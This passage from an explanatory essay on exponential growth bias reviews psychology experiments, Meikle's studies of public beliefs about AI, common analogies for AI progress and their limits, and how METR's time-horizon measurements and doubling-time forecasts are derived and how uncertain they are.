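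Asking about time helped even more. Part of the improvement comes from the units, because a guess that is off by a factor of two in cases is off by only three days. But people also seem to draw on a different and better intuition when they estimate a date. An epidemic that grew at a constant percentage rate from 974 to 15,000 cases in 30 days would need 76 days to reach a million, yet the median student who knew only the growth rate answered 30. The students did almost as well on the slower epidemic, where the right answer was about 80 days and the medians were 90 and 80, which suggests that they weren't just choosing "a month" as a natural guess.

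The bias was worst in the question about avoided cases. Students who were told the doubling time gave median estimates of 256,000 cases for the fast epidemic and 15,000 for the slow one. The difference is 241,000, but their median estimate of the cases avoided by slowing the epidemic was 82,000. Schonger and Sele conclude that people misjudge a change in the growth rate more severely than their errors about each rate would imply. People face the same difficulty when they hear that METR's time horizon now doubles every four months instead of seven, which sounds like only a modest acceleration.

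People also judge exponential growth more accurately when they see the inverse of the growing quantity. For example, if duckweed doubles every day, the area of water per plant halves every day. In Timmers and Wagenaar's *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), participants saw exponential processes as falling series covering the years 1971 to 1975. One group predicted the value for 1980, and another said when the series would reach a given level. The falling series made the error considerably smaller.

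### Graphs and log scales

A log scale turns exponential growth into a straight line, and people are good at extending straight lines. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots, either by pointing or by naming a number. Their answers were precise and largely unbiased when the trend was linear. The difficulty therefore lies in extending curves, and a log scale might remove it.

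In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (Hutzler et al., 2021), 122 people each saw 20 charts of an epidemic and predicted how it would grow. They underestimated growth most on linear scales, especially when the epidemic was at a more advanced stage. On log scales, their predictions could be close to correct.

Some researchers worry that log scales make exponential growth look harmless. Ritwik Banerjee, Joydeep Bhattacharya and Priyama Majumdar found that people predicted coronavirus cases in 2020 better from raw numbers than from a graph. According to Iowa State University's *BBC discusses Bhattacharya paper*, they also speculated that the log-scale charts common in the media had been counterproductive because they make exponential growth look more linear than it is.

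*Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy et al., 2023) partly reconciles these results. According to the editorial *Highlights in psychology*, people in the experiment made more mistakes with log scales when describing a graph, and more with linear scales when predicting how the growth would continue. A reader of a log-scale chart can thus put the next point in the right place without grasping how large the number is. On METR's chart, for example, the rise from one hour to eight looks the same size as the rise from eight hours to 64. A planning chart can use a log scale, but it needs the actual values written next to the line.

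People also judge a trend differently when they see it as a series of yes/no outcomes. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Grace Liu and colleagues showed some participants a town's winter temperatures over several decades and showed others only whether the local lake had frozen each winter. Both records described the same warming, but the second group judged the effect of climate change to be greater. The experiment was not about exponential growth, but it is a controlled version of the threshold effect. People overlook a slow trend in a continuous measure and notice it when a yearly event stops happening.

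### Awareness and teaching

Knowing about the bias doesn't protect people from it. Schonger and Sele report that among the Swiss students who estimated numbers of cases, 83% of those given the growth rate and 91% of those given the doubling time believed that most of the others had guessed too low. Most of the students who believed this had also guessed too low.

People are also too confident in their answers. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that participants who were paid according to their performance strongly overestimated their accuracy. The experiment separates arithmetic problems, which a calculator can solve, from conceptual ones, such as not understanding what exponential growth is. Someone who sets up the wrong calculation will get a wrong answer even with a calculator. The amount participants would pay for help with the arithmetic was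 almost unrelated to how much it would help them.

*Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a systematic review, cites studies that found the bias even among people with an advanced mathematical education. In some of the experiments that Schonger and Sele cite, teaching partly reduced the bias, and in others it had almost no effect. The short lesson that Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave their participants reduced errors with both kinds of scale. Participants with more mathematical training did no better than the others before the lesson, but they learned more from it.

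The easiest remedies therefore change how the question is asked rather than trying to change how the person thinks. Someone who wants a sound intuitive judgment about a fast-growing quantity should give its doubling time and ask when it will reach a particular level.

### Do people underestimate AI?

Meikle's doctoral thesis, *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), applies these ideas to AI and distinguishes two reasons why people might underestimate the technology. They may be unaware of how fast exponential growth adds up, or unwilling to accept where it leads. All six studies in the thesis used American participants recruited through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

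Meikle's study, one of the six, measures the bias directly. Meikle asked 455 people how much a $1 deposit would be worth after 20 and 40 years. Each saw one of six yearly growth rates, with the first three years worked out as an example, and had to answer without calculating.

| Yearly growth | Right answer after 20 years | Guessed too low | Right answer after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
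| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45.26 | 79% |
| 25% | $86.74 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11.1 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |

At 250% and 500% growth, at least 94% of people guessed too low. Meikle measured accuracy as the difference in dollars between the guess and the right answer. That difference grows with the right answer even if people always miss by the same percentage, so the shares in the table are better evidence that faster growth is harder to judge.

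When the dollar doubled every year, the average guess was about a third of the right answer after 20 years but only about a sixteenth after 40. People underestimated by a larger factor as time went on, which fits Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula better than one in which the factor stays constant. A few high guesses dominate these averages, and the typical guess after 20 years missed by about 98% of the right answer.

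Meikle then looked for the same error in beliefs about AI. In September 2017, he gave 213 people a list of twelve tasks and asked in what year computers or robots would be able to do each one, or had already done it. Meikle considered four of the tasks to have been achieved between 2015 and 2017: beating a human at matching images, identifying types of cancer, beating a professional poker player and scanning legal documents for errors. The median answers for these four ranged from 2020 to 2030, and between 5% and 15% of participants thought computers would never do them. For four tasks whose completion was debatable, such as writing news articles that readers could not distinguish from human work, the median answers were between 2025 and 2030.

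These people did underestimate AI, but the result doesn't show that exponential growth bias was the cause. A program had beaten four professional poker players only eight months earlier. Someone who had missed the news would have given a late date regardless of what they thought about growth rates.

Exponential growth bias should show up more clearly in forecasts. Meikle asked 388 members of the public questions from two earlier surveys of AI experts, expecting them to give later dates than the experts had, but they gave earlier ones. The median participant saw an even chance of machines that can do most human jobs by 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts, and an even chance of a computer passing an hour-long Turing test by 2030, compared with 2040. (In a Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and has to tell whether it is a machine.) For dates with a 90%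 chance, the gaps widened to 20 and 25 years, respectively.

The comparison doesn't rule out the bias, because experts can also expect progress to be too slow. It does show that the public's view of AI isn't just the experts' view with later dates. People can be unaware of what AI already does and still expect human-level machines early, perhaps because they get their dates from films and headlines rather than by extrapolating.

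### Unwelcome conclusions

Meikle's other three studies tested motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what one would like to be true. In one, 802 people chose how far apart humans and computers are in intelligence, and then how fast computers improve each year, from 1% to 250%. They then saw what their two answers implied for 50 years ahead and rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 7. For example, someone who said that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improve by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Half of the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees.

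People agreed slightly less with their own conclusion when it was about humans (4.29 on average) than when it was about chimpanzees (4.54). This difference explains about 1% of the variation in the answers. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the gap was larger (4.31 against 4.89) and explained about 3% of the variation.

The chimpanzee group makes this a better test. People can agree that computers now improve by 50% a year and still reasonably reject such a forecast, because they may not expect that rate to last another 50 years. But this applies to both groups, so it cannot easily explain the difference between them. The larger gap among people who chose fast growth is weaker evidence, because they chose the rate after Meikle had assigned them to the human or chimpanzee group, and the assignment may have influenced who chose a high rate.

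A further 639 people rated four statements about technology, for example that by 2060 computers and robots will be able to do most of what humans do today. One group read the bare statements, another read versions with a pleasant consequence, such as the freedom to pursue one's passions, and a third read versions with an unpleasant one, such as mass unemployment. Adding a pleasant consequence left average agreement almost unchanged (4.15, compared with 4.16 for the bare statements), while adding an unpleasant one lowered it to 3.66, a drop of about 0.4 standard deviations.

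That pattern looks like aversion, but it could have another cause. The third group had to agree with two claims, that the machines will be capable and that unemployment will follow. A person could accept the first and doubt the second on economic grounds. The pleasant version also contained two claims, and it did not reduce agreement. That counts against this explanation only if people think freedom is as likely to follow as unemployment.

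The last study, with 909 participants, tested the two biases together. It described computers as either helping with or taking over American jobs, with the number of jobs affected growing by 50,000, 10% or 50% a year. Participants then rated how much they agreed that this would extend to essentially all jobs by 4516, 2101 or 2055, respectively. They agreed more when computers would help with jobs than when computers would take them over (4.09 against 3.48, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations), and more when growth was slowest than when it was fastest (3.99 against 3.63, or 0.20 standard deviations). Meikle had also predicted that people would resist fast growth most when its consequences were bad. The data did not support this, though he notes that the sample may have been too small to detect the effect.

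The comparison of growth rates is hard to interpret because the dates changed along with the rates. People may doubt that anything so drastic could happen by 2055. That date is also too late. Starting from 50,000 jobs in 2018 and growing 50% a year, the number would pass 125 million, the total number of American jobs, in 2038, so participants in the 50% group judged a milder claim than the premises supported.

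*Unaware and Unaccepting*, a 2024 paper by Meikle and Bryan Bonner in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*, reports two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas, people underestimated what AI can do, and they rejected unwelcome implications of its progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Meikle attributed this to people not wanting to live in a world where AI is smarter than they are.

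Judging by the thesis, unwillingness has a modest effect. It moved average agreement by between a quarter and two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, whereas people who extrapolated fast growth without calculating were often wrong by a factor of fifty or more. But a calculator corrects only the extrapolation errors, not the unwillingness.

### When nobody knows the growth rate

In laboratory tasks, the experimenter sets the growth rate and how long it lasts, so any guess below the right answer is a mistake by definition. Nobody can score a forecast about AI this way, because people disagree about both the growth rate and how long it will last.

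Suppose someone predicts that METR's time horizon will be 50 times as long in three years. If it keeps doubling every four months, it will be 512 times as long. The forecaster may have the bias and be giving too much weight to the linear part of the calculation. She may instead think the horizon doubles every 6.4 months, which gives about 50, or she may expect growth to slow down. Any of these could explain her forecast, but only the first is an arithmetic error. People can also assume too high a rate, for instance after a burst of new results.

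The bias causes larger errors in longer forecasts. A forecaster who knows the doubling time but assumes linear growth makes no error over one doubling. Over three doublings, he expects 4 times the starting value instead of 8, and over nine doublings, 10 times instead of 512. With a doubling time of four months, he would be right about a model released in four months, but his forecast would be half the true value at one year and about one-fiftieth of it at three years. Good short-term predictions therefore don't show that a person's long-term expectations are free of the bias.

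An experiment could separate disagreement about the growth rate from the tendency to underestimate exponential growth by asking each participant for the current doubling time of some AI capability and its level in three years. If the predicted level was lower than the doubling time implied, researchers would ask whether the participant expected a slowdown. Meikle's study of humans and chimpanzees came close to this design, but its survey gave participants the multiplied result, so it measured whether they accepted the answer, not whether they could calculate it.

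## Analogies for exponential growth and where they fail

Writers who want people to take exponential growth in AI seriously often use an analogy instead of a doubling time. An analogy makes the growth easier to imagine, but it adds details that may not apply to AI, such as a known cause of growth or a fixed number of doublings.

### Grains on a chessboard

In an old story, the inventor of chess asks a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), used the story to describe computing power. After 32 squares, the ruler owes about 4 billion grains, the crop of one large field. After all 64, he owes 18 quintillion, which would take rice fields with twice the area of the Earth's surface, oceans included.

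In the chessboard story, the grains stand for computing power or capability, the squares for equal periods of time, and the ruler for a public that sees nothing alarming until late. Kurzweil's real-world example was the internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, unnoticed by the general public. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes in the same amount of time, and the effect was obvious.

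Kurzweil also coined the phrase "the second half of the chessboard" for the stage at which exponential growth starts to have large practical effects. By his count, computing had reached this stage by 2001, after slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War. According to GovLoop's *The second half of the chessboard*, *The Second Machine Age* (2014) placed the start of the second half around when it was published. Around 2026, Livewire Markets' *The problem with exponentials* said the second half would start "soon".

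The halfway line on the chessboard is as arbitrary as the knee of the curve. Growth continues at the same rate on the 33rd square, and which square AI is on depends on what counts as the first grain. Swords's *The second half of the chessboard* starts with GPT-2, which in 2019 could do tasks that take people a few seconds, and ends with models that can do 15 hours' work or more. That is about 14 doublings, which puts AI on the 15th square. Mustafa Suleyman's *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026) starts with the roughly 10^14 operations used to train early systems and ends with more than 10^26. (Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, calls this growth in training data, but his unit measures computation.) That is about 40 doublings, which puts AI on the 41st square.

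The analogy of doubling grains also blurs the difference between what goes into AI and what comes out. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out that in computer chess, hardware and algorithm performance both grew exponentially for more than 30 years, while ratings rose linearly.

The chessboard story also gives no reason for the doubling to continue. The inventor's rule sets it in advance, yet even a ruler who owned today's entire world wheat harvest could not fill the 54th square. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used the story to argue that exponential growth soon ends in a finite world. Livewire Markets used it to introduce a projection in which AI does 59 years of human work in a few days by mid-2035. The projection's figure for 2033 is 32,800 hours, which is "nearly 4 years" only if people work around the clock, and about 16 years for someone who works 2,000 hours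 a year.

In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes a drop of water that doubles every minute. It would fill London's Wembley Stadium in 46 minutes, but ten minutes before the end the stadium would still be less than 0.1% full. The calculation requires knowing the size of the stadium, and nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI.

### The early weeks of Covid-19

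Covid-19 is the most popular comparison, probably because most readers remember being surprised by it. Klein used it to introduce Amodei in the 2024 interview *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, explaining that if cases double every three days, one case becomes about 1,000 in 30 days, a million in 60 and a billion in 90. In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* that commentators were dismissing AI as they had dismissed the pandemic when its trend was already clear.

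The Covid analogy that spread furthest came from Matt Shumer's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026). Shumer, who runs an AI company, asked readers to recall February 2020, three weeks before the pandemic disrupted daily life, and wrote that AI was now in the same "this seems overblown" phase. He urged them to pay for the best models, experiment for an hour a day, build up savings and be careful about new debt.

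The comparison with COVID-19 correctly shows that a low number today is weak evidence of a low number later. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* retells the philosopher Will MacAskill's version, in which news reports said it was too soon for alarm because the virus had infected only 300 people outside China. Readers who looked at the growth rate instead reached a better conclusion.

Epidemiologists knew why Covid infections were multiplying. In Uni Nova's *Even mathematicians sometimes get it wrong*, the mathematician Helmut Harbrecht explains that each infected person passed the virus to about 3.5 others within four days, as long as the population had no immunity. One infection therefore led to about 12 new ones after eight days and 43 after twelve, doubling about every 2.2 days. AI growth follows no such rule, and it continues only if companies keep buying more compute and researchers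 keep finding better methods. Infections can also be counted, at least in principle, whereas the same AI progress looks linear when measured in ECI points and exponential when measured in task lengths. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* concedes that the case for continued growth is weaker for AI than it was for Covid.

COVID cases also did not keep growing exponentially. In *AI Is Not Covid*, John Coogan replied to Shumer that cases followed a logistic curve, because a virus that has infected a billion people cannot infect ten times as many. This limits the final total, but it doesn't explain why the first waves peaked. In most European countries, they peaked in spring 2020, when only a few percent of the population had been infected. Infections slowed because people stayed at home and governments closed schools and businesses.

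Forecasts of an epidemic can therefore fail because people act on them. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Ebola could reach 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by January 2015 without further measures. The West African epidemic had about 28,600 reported cases in total. A full comparison with Covid would include the question of whether people should slow AI down as well as prepare for it. Shumer writes that "the trajectory only goes one direction" and asks people only to adapt.

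The Covid comparison also poorly predicts who will be affected. Anyone could catch Covid, but Coogan expects AI to change software work first and to affect surgeons and teachers much less, because their work is physical or face to face. Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, adds that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, while AI has to pass through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules. Three weeks is therefore a poor guide to how fast AI will change work, and Shumer himself gives one to five years for most office work. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right*, accept that AI can do long tasks at record speed but call the tone and conclusions of his essay irresponsible.

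### Amodei's accelerating spaceship

In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei said the pace of AI feels to him like travelling on a spaceship that is accelerating away from Earth at close to the speed of light. While the traveller sleeps the first night, two days pass on Earth. Three days pass during the second night, and four during the third. The traveller stands for the head of an AI company, and Earth for the events he has to deal with.

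The numbers 2, 3 and 4 rise by equal steps, so they describe linear growth. Special relativity gives a different sequence. Suppose a ship starts from rest and its crew feels a constant acceleration a. After a time τ on the ship's clock, Earth time passes faster than ship time, as measured from Earth, by a factor of

cosh(aτ/c) = ½(e^(aτ/c) + e^(−aτ/c))

where c is the speed of light. The second term soon becomes negligible, and the factor then grows exponentially. If it reached 2 after one day aboard, it would reach 7 after two days and 26 after three.

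That would take an acceleration more than 460 times Earth's gravity, which no crew could survive. At an acceleration of one Earth gravity, the factor is 1.6 after a year aboard, 4 after two years, 11 after three and 31 after four. After that it doubles about every eight months, which happens to be close to the seven-month doubling time that METR first reported for time horizons.

Amodei was describing the load on a decision-maker, so the exact sequence matters little. A person can make only so many decisions in a day, however many events happen. He concluded that leaders should respond calmly and rationally, as a surgeon does during an operation. The analogy does not describe how fast the models improve.

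Even as a picture of workload, the spaceship analogy fails if taken literally. Radio signals from Earth have to catch up with a ship that keeps accelerating away, so the crew would receive less news each day. After a year of accelerating at 1 g, they would get about eight and a half hours of Earth's news in every 24 hours on board. They would learn how much they had missed only when they came home, like a user who tries an AI model once and returns two years later.

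The analogy also leaves out what drives the acceleration. Even an ideal rocket that turned all its fuel into light would have to start at 62 times its final mass to accelerate at 1 g for four years. In AI, the closest equivalent to that fuel is compute, and companies have to keep buying more of it. Amodei also helps decide how hard to push AI development, whereas the traveller in his analogy only wakes up to the consequences.

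### Rising water over a landscape of skills

In his 1998 essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape and computer performance to water slowly flooding it. Arithmetic and memorization lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Moravec expected the water to cover the peaks within about fifty years and suggested building arks.

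The rising-water analogy shows the role of thresholds. The water rises steadily, but each place floods suddenly, and the terrain determines how many places flood at once. If the water rises one metre a year, a village spread over 20 metres of hillside takes 20 years to flood completely. A village on a plain, with only half a metre between its highest and lowest houses, takes six months. Horses left American farms slowly because the thresholds for replacing them were spread out, like the houses on the hillside.

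Moravec's single water level implies that machines acquire skills in one fixed order, from easy to hard. He was right that hand-eye coordination would stay hard for machines for a long time, but language models learned to hold a fluent conversation before they could reliably prove theorems. A model can also be strong at one task and weak at a similar one. For example, the leading models on Epoch's index fell short at tasks in Epoch's own office.

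Shumer uses the same image of rising water to describe one person, who notices that it has reached his chest. His advice amounts to moving to higher ground, which means work that depends on long-standing trust, physical presence or a legal duty to sign off. He adds that none of these offers permanent protection. People also have to guess how exposed their own occupation is, because AI may be able to do some of its tasks years before the rest.

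### A mountain too steep to ski

In 2023, Scott Alexander used Mount Everest to distinguish continuity from slowness, which people often confuse. The face of Everest is continuous, he wrote on his blog Astral Codex Ten, because points a millimetre apart differ little in height, but nobody would want to ski down it. AI progress could likewise be continuous and still be too fast to handle.

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Much more capable systems would follow within a year. His model measures the distance between 20% and 100% in training compute, adjusted for better algorithms. The gap could be anywhere from 10-fold to a billion-fold, with about 10,000-fold the most likely. In the model, AI speeds up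 AI research, so progress gets faster in the later part, like a descent that gets steeper.

The mountain analogy is a useful correction for people who hear "gradual" and relax, but it also suggests that anyone can see the slope. Davidson's slope comes from a model with 16 main parameters and 50 additional ones, and Alexander calls each number "at best an educated guess". The result depends heavily on bottlenecks, and the fast section disappears if a few tasks that only people or factories can do hold up the rest. Davidson also counts what AI could do in principle, but companies might take much longer than three years to put it to use.

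A skier can't easily stop halfway down a steep face, so the analogy supports preparing before the descent, even if the first few metres look easy.

### History compressed into a few years

Other analogies describe fast progress as history sped up. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists who think a thousand times faster than today's, so that one year "would be like a millennium". Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* has a milder version, in which AI brings 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

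Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, uses an analogy to describe what a period of rapid AI progress might feel like. He imagines a person in England who lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences time 100 times more slowly than everyone else, so the 500 years feel like five. In the first year, kings and religions change, but people still read by candlelight and travel by horse. In the fourth, railways appear in January, the telegraph in March, the telephone in July and electric light in August. The speed-up stays at 100 throughout, so the sense of upheaval grows because daily life changed more in the nineteenth century than in the sixteenth.

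These stories are about the people who have to adapt. Laws, careers and habits that suit one generation would have to change several times within a few years. In Kokotajlo's story, however, only one person is slow in a society that invents, builds and votes at normal speed, whereas with fast AI everyone is slow, including the people who build factories, run medical trials and pass laws. Alexander gives a counterexample from a debate about such limits, in which ancient Romans with complete plans for a stealth bomber would still need centuries to build up the coal, oil, steel and microchip industries it requires.

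"Years of progress" also has no agreed unit. Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the current rate, because the rate doubles every decade. He seems to have applied the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, since smooth doubling gives about 14,800. More importantly, nobody can check either figure. By his reasoning, the 25 years after 2001 should have brought a hundred years of progress, but there is no way to measure whether they did.

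### The analogies compared

| Analogy | What grows | Who is surprised | Ceiling | Action implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | grains, by a fixed rule | the ruler who agreed | 64 squares, though the harvest runs out earlier | work out the total before agreeing |
| Covid-19 | infections | people who looked only at current cases | the population, though behaviour bent the curve earlier | prepare early and slow the spread |
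| Spaceship | Earth time per day aboard | the traveller | none on the ratio, but fuel limits the trip | stay calm and decide rationally |
| Rising water | machine performance | people on high ground | none in the picture | move higher or build an ark |
| Mountain | the share of jobs AI can do | people who take "gradual" to mean slow | all jobs | prepare before the descent |
| Compressed history | change within a human lifetime | everyone who lives at human speed | work that cannot be sped up | prepare people and institutions in advance |

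### Does exponential language make AI sound inevitable?

Analogies to rising water or mountains can make a contested forecast sound like a law of nature, because neither depends on human decisions. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) criticizes exponential language on these grounds. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes about AI's long-term effects are mainly about how history and technology work, and that technical expertise cannot settle them. In their account, Kurzweil, Suleyman and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman all treat exponential growth as a property of technology itself. Suleyman's book *The Coming Wave* names ordinary causes, such as demand and falling costs, but Fisher and Severini conclude that it ultimately relies on a "reified metaphor", a figure of speech treated as a real thing.

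In *The Exponential Compute Ramp*, Suleyman writes that further progress in AI depends on the explosion of computation continuing, and then adds, "It will." He then describes better chips and software, which give reason to expect more growth but don't guarantee it. In his 2026 article, he also writes that people evolved for a linear world, in which walking for twice as long takes you twice as far. That is a fair description of exponential growth bias, but it makes anyone who doubts the forecast look bad at arithmetic, even someone who expects the growth rate to fall.

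Fisher and Severini recount that the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 from the doubling of coal extraction. He later extended it to human thought and expected progress to become almost infinitely fast by 2025 at the latest. Kevin Kelly objected to Kurzweil's charts in his online book The Technium, arguing that exponential growth always seems about to shoot up "just about now". Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that he used "singularity" to mean a horizon that is hard to see beyond, not a point of infinite growth. This addresses the objection about infinity but not Kelly's point about timing, because the limit of what people can foresee also moves forward as time passes.

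Defenders reply that the analogies only illustrate trends that researchers have measured. *Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* starts from measurements that do not depend on the analogies, including the doubling time of task lengths and more than threefold yearly growth in both compute and algorithmic efficiency. It claims only that rapid growth is fairly likely. Fisher and Severini call this position "weak" transformationalism, and their objection to inevitability has much less force against it.

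The reply works for claims that stay close to the data. METR's charts support claims about how task lengths have grown and, with less certainty, how they will grow over the next year or two. They don't show that growth will continue for another 18 doublings, as it would have to do to reach the second half of Swords's chessboard, or that every occupation will be affected within a few weeks of the others. Those two claims come from the analogies and need separate evidence.

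Sceptics of exponential growth can also go wrong by extrapolating from a fitted curve. The forecaster Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that all natural exponential growth turns out to be part of an S-curve. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini note that US adoption is now about 92% and still rising.

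Belief in an exponential trend can also help sustain it. Kurzweil quotes an IBM research chief who described Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, as "a set of industry expectations and goals". Fisher and Severini think that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Companies that believe AI forecasts buy more compute, which speeds up the growth they expect. Covid forecasts had the opposite effect, because people who believed them stayed at home and slowed the virus.

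## Whether the AI trends are exponential and how far they can be projected

METR's time horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but the growth rate depends on which models the trend line includes. That choice can make forecasts from the same data differ about fivefold one year ahead and more than a hundredfold three years ahead.

### From task results to a trend line

METR derives a model's time horizon from its successes and failures on about 230 tasks. METR (2026) gives the formula for the curve that it fits to these results. If a task takes people a time t, the model's probability of completing it is

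p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where σ is the S-shaped function that Epoch also uses. A program finds the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. When t equals h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. The two numbers also give the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its chart in February 2026, had a 50% horizon (h) of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. This gives a β of about 0.6, meaning that each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by about a third.

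Some tasks closely resemble each other, so METR groups them into about 80 families and gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. Nine tasks in one family then count as much as three unrelated tasks. METR also repeats the fit on many random samples of families, tasks and attempts to find out how much a horizon depends on the particular tasks.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

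### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

The best models' time horizons lie near the upper end of METR's task suite, where there is little data. In January 2026, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

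Models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few minutes, and these failures also distort the result. They would be almost impossible under a steep curve, so the fitted curve is shallower, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks. When METR's analyst counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved.

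| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published figure | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 hours |
| correcting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| correcting for errors and leaving out public tasks | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Five machine-learning research tasks account for most of the difference that the public tasks make. On one of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded every time, while its predecessor, Opus 4.5, never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the successes are genuine, so the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result. The correction for errors in the human times is also very uncertain.

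The lowest figure in the table is less than half the published one. At a doubling time of four months, the difference is less than five months of growth, so the choice of analysis matters little for estimating roughly when a model will reach a given horizon. It matters more for the slope, because the same corrections barely change the older models' horizons. From GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in March 2023, to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled every 4.6 months on average using the published figure for Opus 4.6, or every 5.4 months using the lowest.

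In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, which extend the range but make human times harder to obtain. Newsroom America describes those times as estimates.

### How the starting date changes the forecast

In January 2026, METR published doubling times for three periods, each ending with the newest models at the time. The table shows the horizon each doubling time would give after two years, starting from 12 hours in February 2026. In the last column, a working year is 2,000 hours.

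| Models released since | Doubling time | Horizon in February 2028 | As working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | about 160 hours | 4 weeks |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | about 570 hours | 14 weeks |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | about 3,600 hours | 1.8 years |

The highest forecast of horizon length is 23 times the lowest, but the forecast dates for reaching a given horizon are much closer together. AI would reach a horizon of 160 hours, about a month's work, in January 2027 at the fastest rate, June 2027 at the middle rate and February 2028 at the slowest. METR could hardly check a 3,600-hour horizon in its usual way, because timing people on tasks that long would take nearly two years.

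The choice of tasks also affects the measured growth rate. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The change lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR considers the larger suite better but says it measures a slightly different trend.

Researchers disagree about whether the speed-up in 2024 reflects a lasting change. In *Straight lines on graphs*, a METR researcher who writes as joelbkr doubts that reinforcement learning explains most of it. He points out that companies now train models on tasks like METR's, because both training and METR's tests need answers that a computer can check. The measured gain would then be real but cover a narrower range of tasks than it appears to. The longer tasks may also favour AI models, for example by letting them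 check their score any number of times. And with about 20 effective data points, he says, the speed-up could partly be chance.

Results in other fields suggest that METR's tasks are not a special case. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and programming, with doubling times of two to six months. But answers in these fields, like those to METR's tasks, are easy to check. joelbkr starts by assuming that writing quality and research judgment improve at a similar rate from a lower level. Naam disputes this, citing OpenAI's internal data. He estimates that the 80% horizon on the company's real research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

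A forecaster choosing one line could reasonably use the middle one, because the period since 2019 includes models that did very different work and the period since 2024 is short. In a January 2026 note for METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors wrote that many people overstate the precision of its measurements. He also put the growth since the study's publication at about sixfold in nine months, or a doubling every 3.5 months.

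### Why an early logistic curve looks exponential

No quantity can grow exponentially for ever, so a trend that looks exponential today may be the first part of a logistic curve. Such a curve has the formula

L(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, r the initial growth rate and t₀ the turning point, at which the curve has reached half its ceiling and begins to flatten. Long before t₀, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and L is almost the same as K·e^(r(t − t₀)), which is an exponential. Dividing one formula by the other gives exactly 1 − f, where f is the fraction of the ceiling that the quantity has reached. A quantity at 5% of its ceiling therefore lies only 5% below the exponential.

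The growth rate also falls by the fraction f, so the current doubling time is the original one divided by 1 − f. The table assumes an original doubling time of four months.

| Fraction of the ceiling | Gap below the exponential | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4.04 months |
| 10% | 10% | 4.4 months |
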